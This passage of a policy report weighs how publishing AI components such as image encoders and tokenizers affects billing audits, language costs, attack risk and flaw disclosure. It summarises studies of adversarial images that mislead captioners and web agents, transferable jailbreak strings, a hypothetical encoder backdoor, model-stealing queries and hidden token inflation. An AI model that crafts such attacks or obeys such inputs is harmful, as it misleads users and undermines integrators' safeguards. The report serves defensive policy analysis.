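The number of tokens in the model's answer is less certain, because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that produces "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much. The customer can't prove that the model didn't generate the word that way.

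A provider that reported only token splits the model could plausibly have produced would gain much less. In tests on a small Llama model, Velasco and colleagues found that such a provider could overcharge by up to 11.2% when the model's settings allowed very unlikely tokens, and by 0.28% when the settings were stricter. They propose charging by the character instead, which would remove the incentive to misreport tokens. Customers could then check the price of an answer without a tokenizer.

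Many models also write long reasoning that customers pay for but never see, so customers can't count those tokens even with a public tokenizer. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, tested a proposed audit in which the provider submits evidence about its hidden reasoning. By submitting repeated blocks of text, they inflated the count by an average of 1,469% without being detected, which would raise a $100 bill to about $1,569.

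Customers can check token counts more easily when they can see the model's reasoning. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a statistical test for misreported tokens. Hoque and colleagues over-reported tokens by 50.85% without triggering a test of this kind, but they assumed that the provider kept its tokenizer secret. If the tokenizer were public, a customer could recount the tokens in the visible text and would probably notice an overcharge of about 50%.

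These experiments show what a dishonest provider could do, but neither of two audits of real services found the kind of overcharging that is easiest to detect with a public tokenizer.

For *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) bought access to GPT-4o through ten companies that resell other developers' models. Eight charged their published prices. The other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% more than their published prices for the number of tokens they reported, so a customer could have found the overcharge by multiplying the reported token count by the published price.

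Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested for providers that secretly make a model write longer answers. Their test sends a question twice, the second time with a request for more detail. An honest service should give a much longer answer the second time, whereas one that already pads its answers has less room to lengthen them. The test flagged 7 of 15 real services. In trials on four open models, it caught 85.1% of padding on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of honest services, so most of the seven were probably padding, although the test can't prove it. A customer who recounted the tokens would have found nothing wrong, because the model did generate the extra ones.

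Public tokenizers may still deter providers from simply miscounting tokens, since anyone could catch them. Neither audit can show how often providers would miscount if all tokenizers were secret.

Providers could also make their bills easier to check without publishing anything. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the provider signs a receipt for every request, so that an auditor can detect when a bill counts the same receipt twice. The system had little effect on speed in tests on five models. It depends on the provider's cooperation, whereas a customer with a public tokenizer can start counting tokens without it.

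### Comparing costs across languages

Public tokenizers have been more clearly useful in showing that the same content costs more in some languages than in others. Developers build most vocabularies largely from English text, so a common English word is often one token while an Odia word may be many. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) extended an earlier comparison of English and Japanese to 21 more languages.

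*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) measures the difference in token counts between English and 25 combinations of language and script used in India. The test used nine public tokenizers on 2,009 English sentences and their professional translations. In the table, 2 means that a language needs twice as many tokens as English. Sarvam-30B is an open-weight model built for Indian languages.

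| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 1.82 | 3.00 | 1.39 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 5.58 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 6.44 | 1.81 |
| Median of all 25 | 4.98 | 1.82 | 3.00 | 1.53 |

Arimbur and colleagues estimated that a customer support service handling 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would cost about 56,640 rupees in English, 102,829 in Marathi and 283,601 in Odia. The estimate assumes that both the question and the reply are in the customer's language. Sending a long set of English instructions with every chat would narrow the gap between languages. The choice of model affects the cost more than the language does. GPT-4o costs about 16 times as much as Sarvam's larger model for the same English chats, though this comparison doesn't account for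 the quality of the answers.

The extra cost for most of these languages fell sharply between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, whose vocabulary is twice as large. The early research may have encouraged OpenAI to make the change, but the timing alone doesn't establish that. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to serve more languages well.

Having many tokenizers to compare protects against hasty conclusions. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Bengali needs 1.56 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o but about 4.5 times as many on two open-weight models, Qwen2.5 and a Mistral model. The paper suggests that commercial providers have invested more in other languages than the makers of open models have. But the open-weight Sarvam-30B is a clear exception, and Arimbur and colleagues measured a ratio of only 1.95 for Bengali on another Mistral model.

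Anthropic doesn't publish the tokenizer for its current Claude models, but it offers a free online service that counts the tokens in any text a customer submits. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) used this service alongside six public tokenizers. French needed 45% more tokens than English on Claude, compared with 31% to 58% more across all seven tokenizers. Serval measured 124 translations with the public tokenizers but only French and Chinese with Claude, and the Claude measurements took 7,991 requests.

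Serval also found that Claude's tokenizer split the same English news articles into about 84,000 tokens, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 for the other tokenizers. A customer who compared only the price per token would therefore underestimate Claude's relative cost by more than a third. Anthropic also tells customers that the same prompt uses roughly 30% more tokens on its Fable and Mythos models than on models before Claude Opus 4.7.

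A counting service is enough for research on language costs, though it is slower. It is less useful for checking a bill, because the company that sends the bill also does the counting. Anthropic's *Token counting* describes the results as estimates that may differ slightly from actual use. Customers also have to send their text to Anthropic to have it counted.

Google's case shows that to benefit from a published tokenizer, customers need to know which products use it. Arimbur and colleagues left out Gemini because they considered its tokenizer secret, while Serval used the tokenizer of the open Gemma 3 model to represent Gemini 2.0. Google's statement that Gemini 2.5 shares a tokenizer with Gemma 4 would have allowed both teams to include Gemini 2.5.

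Serval and the team behind the Indian study have both designed their own tokenizers, which gives them a reason to emphasise the problem. However, anyone can easily check their counts by running the same public tokenizers on the same sentences.

### Reuse and economic value

The clearest evidence of reuse comes from systems whose developers disclose the components they used, such as LLaVA, Gemma 3 and Imagen. These cases show only the minimum amount of reuse, because makers of closed products often don't disclose their components.

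Download counts don't measure how much a component is used. An automated test that fetches the same file every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that downloads an encoder once and uses it to serve millions of people adds one. Counts also miss indirect reuse. VisionPangu's developers took their encoder from InternVL3, so their download would have counted towards InternVL3 rather than the encoder's original source.

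Prices don't measure this benefit either, because open weights are usually free. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, say they paid nothing to the developers of the Chinese models they used, though the models clearly had some value to both companies.

A better approach is to ask what people would have had to do without the component. If Schlarmann and colleagues had needed to train their own equivalent of CLIP, their project would have taken roughly 500 times as much computation, probably more than a university group could pay for. That is a real saving, but it comes from a single project, carried out when CLIP had few close substitutes.

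Publishing another encoder today could save developers much less, because they can already choose among many public ones. Brown and colleagues' results suggest that some developers could also train an encoder together with the language model at no extra cost. A releaser who discounts the risks because attackers could use another encoder should therefore discount the benefits too, since most honest users could do the same.

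Broader economic arguments rely mainly on evidence from ordinary software. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the benefits of open models outweigh the risks. It notes that more than 60% of websites run on open-source server software, and cites a 2021 European Union report that found large net economic benefits from open-source software. These figures show that openness can create great value, but they can't be used to estimate the value of an open image encoder. The paper also counts it as a disadvantage that developers can't withdraw open models or force users to update.

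### What controlled access would preserve

A company could instead keep a component private and let selected researchers study it under agreed conditions, which would preserve some benefits of publication better than others.

| Benefit | Who receives it | With controlled access for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened encoders | Integrators and their users | Research could continue, but integrators would need permission to use the results |
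| Discovery of weaknesses | Users, if the company acts | Mostly preserved, and possibly improved |
| Checking bills | Customers | Mostly lost |
| Comparing language costs | Customers who don't use English | Mostly preserved |
| Cheaper development | Integrators and researchers with small budgets | Lost, except for the selected researchers |

Controlled access could help researchers search for weaknesses by letting them study the product's actual encoder and compare it with public substitutes, a comparison outsiders can't make today.

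The main drawback of limiting access to selected researchers is that the company decides who gets it and perhaps what they may publish. It has little reason to accept a researcher who wants to show that its product is unsafe or was trained on improper data. The person who used the gpt-oss weights to investigate GPT-5's training data needed no one's approval. An independent body could select the researchers instead, but it would still have to decide in advance which questions were worth asking, and useful work on public components has often come from people nobody had asked to look.

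## Release policies for components

A company that uses a component in a closed product can publish the component or keep it private, but it also has other options, such as publishing a similar component or changing its own copy after the release. To choose sensibly, the company first has to estimate how much risk a release would add.

### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for making that estimate, based on threat modelling in computer security:

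1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the release.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the release adds to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The paper reviewed seven studies of how people might misuse open models and found that six had skipped or only partly covered some of these steps. It also analysed two threats, and found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new tools too. The added risk was considerable for faked sexual images, because open models let people without expertise make pictures of a specific person, and defences are weak.

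All seven studies concern misuse of the open model itself, such as writing scam emails. Someone who downloads an encoder to attack a chatbot harms the users of a different product, so the analysis has to cover both the published component and the product that uses it.

Suppose a company plans to publish the image encoder from its own chatbot. The likely attackers include dishonest sellers and people trying to get prohibited pictures past a filter. They can already prepare pictures on other public encoders, but those encoders work much better against some products than others. The release could therefore add almost no risk or a great deal, depending on the product. Counting queries and closing accounts would do little to stop these attackers, because they experiment offline and upload only the finished picture.

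A company that released an encoder's weights couldn't recall them. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two of OpenAI's models. OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025, but it can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Hosting sites can delete a file, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that this mainly stops casual users.

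A company that releases a component, though, has another remedy. The added danger comes from the match between the public file and the part in the product, and the company can end the match by replacing that part. The developer of a complete open model has no equivalent remedy, because people can misuse the model without such a match.

The answers differ for other kinds of component.

| Published part | What attackers can do already | What the release adds | Main defence | Can the company undo the exposure? |
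|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | Prepare pictures on other public encoders | Exact gradients for one stage, if the product contains that encoder | Harden or change the product's copy | Yes, by replacing the encoder in the product |
| Tokenizer | Compare token counts with known vocabularies | The full vocabulary, with clues about its training text | Software that never turns typed text into reserved tokens | Partly, because the clues stay public |
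| Adapter for a public base model | Query the finished product | Clues about private training data, sometimes a person's face | Keep personal data out of the training | No, once someone has recovered the data |

Kapoor and colleagues warn that their framework isn't enough to decide a release, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits. It also considers only one release at a time, and Bengio and colleagues point out that small additions can accumulate into a large total. Wu and colleagues' web-agent study roughly illustrates how this could happen with encoders. Pictures prepared on the best single CLIP encoder produced the attacker's caption 31% of the time, compared with 71% for pictures prepared on four together. If four companies had published those encoders one after another, starting with the best, the last three would have added about 13 points each on average. Each of those three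 could have called its own contribution modest, although together they would have more than doubled the success rate.

### What a 12-point gap would justify

In the same study, an attacker who knew the agent's open captioner succeeded in 31% of tasks. An attacker who had only public substitutes, against an agent whose captions came from GPT-4o, succeeded in 19%. At face value, knowing the captioner added 12 percentage points to the attacker's success rate.

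If each rate comes from 200 tasks, the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 20 points because of sampling error alone.

How much the gap matters also depends on whether the attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need 3.2 attempts on average with the captioner and 5.3 without it. That difference would hardly matter to a seller who can post dozens of listings, but it would matter more to an attacker whose account the site closes after one failure.

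The result reverses against a different baseline. Sellers who only typed hostile text into a listing did 9 points better than the attacker who used the captioner.

Because of the gap, the company running the agent has good reason to choose a captioner that outsiders can't download, or to compare the captions with the main model's own descriptions. That comparison nearly eliminated the captioner attack. The gap gives little reason to withhold an encoder, because the attacker had the complete captioner. It applies only to agents that have already reached the attacker's picture, so it doesn't mean that publication makes 12% more users unsafe.

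### Secrecy as a defence

Withholding a component protects a product only if secrecy is an effective defence, which security engineers have long doubted. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. A company that followed this principle would assume that attackers have its encoder and build its product to withstand them.

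Nobody has shown how to defend image encoders reliably. Even the best hardened encoders in Malik and colleagues' tests lost more than half of their caption score under the strongest attack. Until a better defence exists, it is worth making attacks harder to carry out and more likely to fail.

An encoder's weights are a poor substitute for a cipher's key, which weakens any argument that a company follows Kerckhoffs's principle by keeping them secret. Replacing an encoder takes training and testing, so it is slower and harder than changing a key. An attacker with a nearly correct encoder also often succeeds, while a nearly correct key is normally useless.

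In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues draw on earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe to explain why openness usually favours defenders in ordinary software. Attackers would probably find many software flaws even without publication, while repairs are usually quick and complete and reach users through automatic updates. Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that openness favours defenders less in AI, where repairs are slower, less complete and harder to spread.

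That argument applies only partly to an encoder. An encoder's weaknesses are hard to repair, which strengthens the case for secrecy. But attackers can learn much of what they need from other encoders, so keeping this one secret may not prevent many attacks.

Secrecy is also less valuable if outsiders can work out the hidden part by querying the product. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used queries to work out the last layer of two closed OpenAI models, ada and babbage. This layer turns the model's internal list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores can't vary freely because the list is much shorter than the vocabulary.

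A very small model might have an internal list of two numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens. Each answer comes with five scores, one per token, but every set of scores is a mixture of the same two patterns. An attacker who collects many sets will find only two independent ones, which reveals the length of the internal list. The attacker can also recover the weights of the layer that turns the list into scores, apart from an unknown transformation that mixes the internal numbers. Carlini and colleagues found lengths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and OpenAI confirmed both. Recovering both models' layers cost less than $20 in queries. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the length and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost up to $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other.

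The attack depended on optional features of the companies' interfaces, and OpenAI and Google changed these after Carlini and colleagues reported the problem. A company can therefore protect a secret part by limiting what its interface returns. Another team had independently found the same weakness, which suggests that keeping it secret wouldn't have protected the companies for long.

Outsiders can also use a component they already know to learn about the private parts of a system. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a 2021 attack on a further-trained version of BERT, a public text model. The developer had frozen the pretrained part and trained only a private final layer. The attackers could compute that layer's inputs and observe its outputs, so they could solve for its weights.

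A service that sells embeddings reveals even more about its model. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) reports that someone could cheaply imitate text encoders sold by OpenAI and Cohere by training small public models on their outputs. It suggests that such a copy could help someone prepare passages that rank unfairly high in a search engine built on the original.

None of these results shows that an outsider could recover a chatbot's image encoder. A chatbot returns words, not its image embeddings, and the layer that Carlini and colleagues recovered is at the opposite end of the system. They saw no obvious way to recover more than that layer, and no immediate practical harm from knowing it. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part of a model when it is small, but that researchers don't know how much harder this gets as the hidden part grows. Secrecy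 probably still protects a large image encoder from being copied, though attackers can still use substitutes.

### Withholding the part or publishing a sibling

The main options for an encoder expose different things to an attacker.

| Option | What attackers can download | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the encoder | Other developers' encoders | Less outside research and reuse |
| Publish a sibling of the deployed encoder | A similar encoder | Training a second encoder |
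| Publish it, then change the product's copy | An earlier version | Retraining and retesting the product |
| Publish a hardened version | A hardened relative of the deployed encoder | Lower accuracy on ordinary pictures |
| Delay or stage the release | Nothing at first, later an old part | Slower outside research |
| Publish after testing | Possibly the exact encoder | Staff time and computation |

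The strongest evidence for withholding an encoder is that Mei and colleagues' attack on LLaVA failed when they prepared it on two other models' encoders. But newer attacks work so well when prepared on substitute encoders that keeping the encoder secret would do little to protect some products. Withholding would also have prevented some of the work on defences, since Schlarmann and colleagues could make their hardened encoder only because OpenAI had published CLIP.

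Publishing a sibling encoder might preserve most of those benefits. The company would train two encoders the same way, use one in its product and publish the other. Outside researchers would have a realistic encoder to study, but attackers wouldn't have exact gradients for the product.

The two encoders should start from different random weights. If one is a further-trained copy of the other, they may remain similar enough for attacks to transfer, since the image jailbreaks in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests transferred only between closely related models. Releasing a new related encoder every few months would also be risky, because attackers could craft images against all the released encoders at once.

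The main doubt about this option is that even a single sibling encoder, trained on the same data with the same methods, might be a better substitute than any other public encoder. Researchers haven't measured this for a leading product. Training two large encoders is also expensive, and a company that can't afford it may prefer to change one encoder after publishing it.

### Changing the product's copy

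After publication, the company can train its own copy of the component further or replace it. The changed version is closer to a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, because the company can change it again if attackers catch up.

The benefit of further training depends on the type. Ordinary further training gave little protection in Lei and colleagues' tests on small encoders. But training CLIP to resist adversarial images took little computation and protected LLaVA well against images crafted using the original CLIP.

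The protection from hardening may not last, because attackers could harden their own copy. It also covers only the company that does the hardening, and other integrators may keep using the published encoder as it is. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that developers of open models state which safety measures they leave to the companies that build on those models. A releaser could include hardening in that list.

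If integrators did make their own changes, an attacker would also find it harder to make one image that fools many products. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar argument about diversity in general. They cite Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that threatened a vast number of computers because so many used similar processors.

A company could instead publish the hardened version and keep the ordinary one in its product. Other integrators would then get a safer component by default. But this would protect the company's own product poorly, because attacks transfer much better from a hardened encoder to an ordinary one than in the other direction.

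The company could also publish the same hardened encoder that it uses in its product. This would be simplest for outside researchers, who could test the actual component, but attackers would have it too. Whichever version the company publishes, some integrators will probably reject a hardened encoder because it is less accurate on ordinary images.

### Delaying or staging access

A company can wait to publish an encoder until its product no longer uses it. Attackers would then get only a substitute for the one in use, provided that the new encoder isn't a further-trained version of the old one. But researchers would study each part only after it had stopped affecting users, and the company might learn of a weakness too late to repair it.

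Staged release means giving access to a small group first. Seger et al. and Casper et al. recommend it for whole models, partly because the developer can watch how people use a model before everyone has it. This advantage mostly disappears when early users run an encoder on their own computers, where the company can't see what they do. Staging could still help if the first users were researchers who agreed to attack the company's product and report what they found.

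Limiting access can also fail. Seger and colleagues note that Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them a week later. A company that chooses staged release should therefore be prepared from the first day for the weights to become fully public.

Casper and colleagues discuss ways to let people use a model without giving them all of it. One is to run part of the model on the user's device and the rest on the company's servers. Another is to publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the company has encrypted. Current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but the smaller of Gemma 4's image encoders has 150 million.

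### Testing before publication

A company can also measure the marginal risk directly by attacking its own product with and without access to the encoder it plans to publish. OpenAI ran a related test before releasing gpt-oss, retraining the model for harmful purposes, as an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become.

The test needs enough pictures to distinguish a real difference from chance. With 100 pictures and success rates near 50%, chance could explain any gap smaller than about 14 points. With 1,000 pictures, that threshold falls to about 4 points. The computing time is manageable. The Thales attack on Qwen2.5-VL's encoder took about 100 seconds per picture. At that speed, two runs of 1,000 pictures each would take about 56 hours on one processor. Attacks that combine several encoders would take longer.

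A good test result may not hold up against later attacks. O-Attack succeeded about twice as often as M-Attack with the same three encoders, so a company that had tested only M-Attack could have badly underestimated the danger. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise says that, for whole models, a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm could follow. The company can't withdraw the public copy, but it could repeat the test whenever a stronger attack appears and change its product's encoder if the gap widens.

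The test also can't cover other companies' products. A company that wants to publish has a reason to choose a weak attack, though an outside tester would reduce this problem.

If a company's product contains the encoder, the evidence best supports keeping a privately hardened copy in the product and testing it against the version the company plans to publish. If the gap is small, there is little reason to withhold the encoder. If it is large, the company can change its copy again or wait to publish. A releaser can skip most of this if nobody's product contains its encoder, but it may not know whether one does.

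### What existing guidance covers

Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. These are harder to find by querying the closed model itself, because its provider controls and monitors access. Seger and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that publishing one model can expose others. Both warnings rest on a 2023 study in which Zou and colleagues used two open language models to find strings of text that also made GPT-4, Bard and Claude obey harmful requests. Zou and colleagues used complete language models, so their study is only indirect evidence about publishing an encoder or a tokenizer.

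Seger and colleagues came closest to proposing a policy for components. They recommended detailed standards for when developers should release each part of a model, based on what people can do with different combinations of parts. As a start, they made a table of weights, code, training data and other items, but it has no entry for encoders, tokenizers or adapters. The nearest entry is for related models within a larger system, which they describe as hard to use on their own. However, an attacker can use an image encoder by itself.

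The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, would base scrutiny on how capable a release is compared with the best closed models. A release above them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One well below them would need only a simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry and the open-source community. An image encoder can't hold a conversation or write code, so it would presumably get the lightest treatment even if a leading product contained an exact copy. For components, it would make more sense to base scrutiny on how closely the published part matches one in use.

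It is unclear whether any laboratory has a release policy that covers open-weight components that end up inside closed frontier systems. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged deployment in the technical reports for 16 prominent open models. They caution that a developer may use a safeguard without reporting it. A laboratory could also have a separate or internal policy on components.

Companies' public statements are only weak evidence of their release policies. Companies have confirmed that some released tokenizers match those in their current products, but they have not confirmed a match for any image encoder. They may be deliberately protecting their encoders, or the difference may just reflect customers' interest in token counts.

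## Disclosure of components and of flaws in them

A company that builds a product from components may owe other people a list of those components and a warning if one of them has a flaw. It could provide either without the other, for example by warning everyone affected while keeping the list private. For closed AI products, it helps to treat these as separate duties because attackers could use a public list to learn which open-weight encoder to download.

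### Lists of components

Software companies already make such lists, called software bills of materials (SBOMs), which cover the components in a program, the components inside those, and so on. When somebody finds a flaw in a common piece of code, an organisation can search its SBOMs to see which of its programs contain that code. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from 13 other countries published guidance that replaced a 2021 document from another US agency. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) says an SBOM should give each component's name, version, producer, licence and identifiers, and its relationship to the other components. The list should be complete enough that if a component isn't on it, people can conclude that a flaw in that component doesn't affect them.

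An ordinary SBOM could still omit an image encoder, because CISA lets authors leave out files that aren't code, and an encoder's weights are a file of numbers. The SBOM might list the program that runs the encoder but not the encoder itself.

The two common formats for these lists are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both now have fields for AI models, which SPDX added in version 3.0, and people often call a list that uses such fields an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that these fields are needed because models and datasets raise questions of origin that ordinary SBOMs don't cover. According to *AIBoMGen* (2026), few organisations make either kind of list, because many don't know about them and the tools are immature.

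In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance on what an SBOM for AI should contain, with separate groups of fields for models, datasets, security and other matters. The table shows how a company might fill in the main fields for an image encoder. In the example, Northfield published the encoder, Harrier, and Exampla trained it further for its own chatbot. Both companies and the encoder are invented.

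| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | Harrier image encoder 2.0, modified |
| Model identifier | exampla-harrier-2.0-r1 |
| Model producer | Northfield (original training); Exampla (further training) |
| Lineage, within the model description | Further-trained from the public Harrier 2.0 |
| Model hash value and algorithm | 9f2c…41ab, SHA-256 |
| Input and output | Images of 448 by 448 pixels; 1,024 embeddings |
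| Licence | Apache 2.0, open-weight |
| Vulnerability referencing | Link to Exampla's security notices |

The hash is a short code that software calculates from the encoder's file. If it equals the hash of the public Harrier file, the two files are almost certainly identical. If it doesn't, the files differ, but the hash doesn't show how much. For example, compressing an encoder to run faster completely changes its hash, even though the encoder behaves almost the same.

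The lineage entry is therefore more useful for a further-trained encoder, though it doesn't show how much the training changed the weights. Exampla could measure how well attacks carry over from the public version and report the result in the guidance's field for security metrics. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group mentions tokenizers only as an example of how a system prepares its input.

Outsiders can't check the list for a closed product, because they don't have the files. An auditor with access to Exampla's servers could recalculate the hash and compare it with the entry. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes a wider shift towards lists that software can verify automatically, but someone still has to give that software access to the files.

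### What a public list would tell attackers

A list of components would help customers of a closed AI product less than it helps users of ordinary software. A hospital that finds flawed code on its own server can often install an update, but a customer who learns that a chatbot contains a flawed encoder can't replace the encoder. The customer can only press the company for a repair, add their own checks or stop using the chatbot for sensitive tasks. CISA also warns that online services change so often that producing a new list for every change could overwhelm both the service's producer and its operator.

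How much the list helps an attacker depends on how easily they could find the encoder without it. Mei and colleagues' attack usually needed the right encoder, but an attacker without the list could try every likely one. Suppose a product contains an exact copy of one of 20 public encoders. Preparing one picture on each encoder would take about 33 minutes, at the 100 seconds per picture that Thales needed for Qwen2.5-VL. The attacker could then upload all 20 pictures and see which one the product misdescribed. The list would save them about half an hour of computing and 19 uploads.

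A real search would probably take longer, since the result from one picture can't rule out an encoder or prove a match. It would still take little effort for anyone planning a serious attack. A company that uses an unmodified public encoder therefore shouldn't expect much protection from keeping the encoder's name secret. Publishing the lineage of a heavily retrained encoder might help attackers more, because it would identify the best substitute, which would be harder to guess. If the encoder has no public relative, attackers who learn its name still have nothing to download.

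A company can also limit who sees the list. CISA accepts access controls if they don't stop authorised parties from sharing the data with each other. An author who leaves something out should state whether they are withholding it or don't know it, and recipients may treat the list as incomplete if an essential entry is missing. Exampla could therefore tell its customers that its product contains an image encoder and that it is withholding the encoder's name.

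A company could give its business customers the full list under a confidentiality agreement, but a popular product may have thousands of customers, and an attacker could become one. Auditors are fewer and can check the entries against the files. A regulator that received lists from many companies could also notice that the companies all depended on the same encoder, which no single company or auditor would see.

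*Trust in Software Supply Chains* (2023) proposes sharing AI bills of materials through verifiable credentials, which are signed digital statements that the recipient can check. An auditor could use one to certify that Exampla had tested its encoder against a particular attack, without naming the encoder. Sharing only hashes could still reveal which encoder Exampla used, because anyone who obtained them could calculate the hashes of the public encoders and look for a match.

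For most closed products, the best compromise seems to be giving the full list of components to an auditor and a regulator and a shorter list to customers. Independent researchers would still not know which encoder to study.

### Warning everyone who uses a flawed encoder

Suppose a researcher discovers a backdoor in Harrier that gives any picture containing a certain pattern the embeddings of a harmless scene. Security researchers usually handle such a discovery through coordinated disclosure, in which they privately tell the people who can repair the flaw, give them time to act, and then publish.

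The researcher would start with Northfield, but Northfield may not know who downloaded Harrier, and the integrators may not have told anyone. Existing reporting systems wouldn't help much. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 of them, run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases, and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Whoever finds a flaw has to contact each company separately, and the 12 forms have from 4 to about 20 required fields. Most record little about the affected system beyond the model's name, although developers told the team they also need to know the version and how the user accessed it.

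Longpre and colleagues built a system that lets a reporter fill in one form and send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. If the report names a model, the system suggests recipients. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so companies that would receive the reports had some say in the design. But they did not address flaws that spread through the AI supply chain, which they left to future work. Their examples include flaws that pass from one model to another through fine-tuning, and flaws in a shared encoder are much like these.

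*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) recommends standard flaw reports, legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith, and better ways to distribute reports to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes one way to distribute them, in which companies subscribe to labels at a coordination centre. Meta, for example, could ask for every report labelled "Llama 3.3".

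Subscriptions would largely remove the conflict between warning people and exposing them. Exampla could subscribe to reports on Harrier without telling the public that it uses Harrier. It could also subscribe to reports on encoders it doesn't use, so that the centre couldn't be sure what was in the product. The centre would have to check its subscribers, because attackers would want the same reports. Its store of unrepaired flaws would also be a target for break-ins. Each company would have to know which earlier encoders its own was derived from. VisionPangu's encoder came from InternVL3, whose encoder was itself built from an earlier one, and developers of a similar product might not think to subscribe to reports on that earlier encoder.

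#### Repairs and delays

Northfield can publish a repaired Harrier, but only the integrators can put it into their products. Exampla trained its copy further, so it would have to repeat that training on the new version and test the whole chatbot again. In the meantime it could block pictures that contain the pattern, check descriptions with a second model, or stop using the chatbot to screen uploads. If Northfield had a chatbot of its own, it could repair that before its competitors knew about the flaw. A coordinator who told everyone on the same day would prevent this.

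Researchers usually set the publication date in advance so that a slow company can't postpone it forever. The CERT Coordination Center, a disclosure body at Carnegie Mellon University, has long used 45 days as its standard, and Google's Project Zero has used 90. Those periods suit ordinary software better than a large model, because fixing a model may require retraining the encoder, the projector and perhaps the language model, and there is no customary period for retraining.

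If retraining is the only remedy, the researcher could publish in two stages. After 90 days, they could disclose which versions of Harrier have the backdoor, what it does and how to limit the damage. They could withhold the pattern until the main integrators had replaced the encoder or a set final date had passed. A company that had never heard of the problem would then get a public warning before attackers got the pattern.

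Delaying disclosure is less useful if the flaw is that slightly altered pictures fool the encoder. Hardening the encoder only reduces that problem, so waiting for a complete fix could mean waiting indefinitely. Meanwhile, users would not know how easily a product could misread a picture. A short delay still makes sense for a new and much stronger attack, because it gives companies time to add filters.

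#### What researchers have reported

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) examines failures that pass between the stages of language-model systems. Its team contacted the affected providers, just as Carlini and colleagues reported their attack to OpenAI and Google. The team published its method and cleaned-up examples but reserved the full transcripts for those providers and peer reviewers. It could also give both groups a cryptographic commitment, a code that lets an auditor confirm later that everyone received the same unaltered data.

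Both teams attacked the products of identifiable companies, so they knew whom to contact. But attacks through public encoders work on many products at once. O-Attack succeeded against models from at least six developers, so warning them all would have meant at least six reports.

Some companies might not treat such a report as a security matter. *Unvalidated Trust* notes that major providers' rules separate a model's misbehaviour from flaws that affect their infrastructure or users' accounts. A misread picture looks like misbehaviour even if it is caused by a flawed component that other companies also use. Longpre and colleagues found that Google recognises four categories of attack through prompts, but its vulnerability programme accepts only three.

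### What European law requires

As of December 2026, European law imposes very few obligations on someone who publishes an encoder for free, and more on a company that builds one into a product.

| Rule | Releaser of a free, open encoder | Company with the encoder in a closed product |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Probably nothing | Documents the model as a whole |
| AI Act, suppliers to high-risk systems | Exempt | Answers for the finished system |
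| Cyber Resilience Act, since September 2026 | Usually nothing | Reports flaws that attackers are exploiting |
| Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | Usually nothing | Keeps an SBOM and reports flaws to the component's maintainer |

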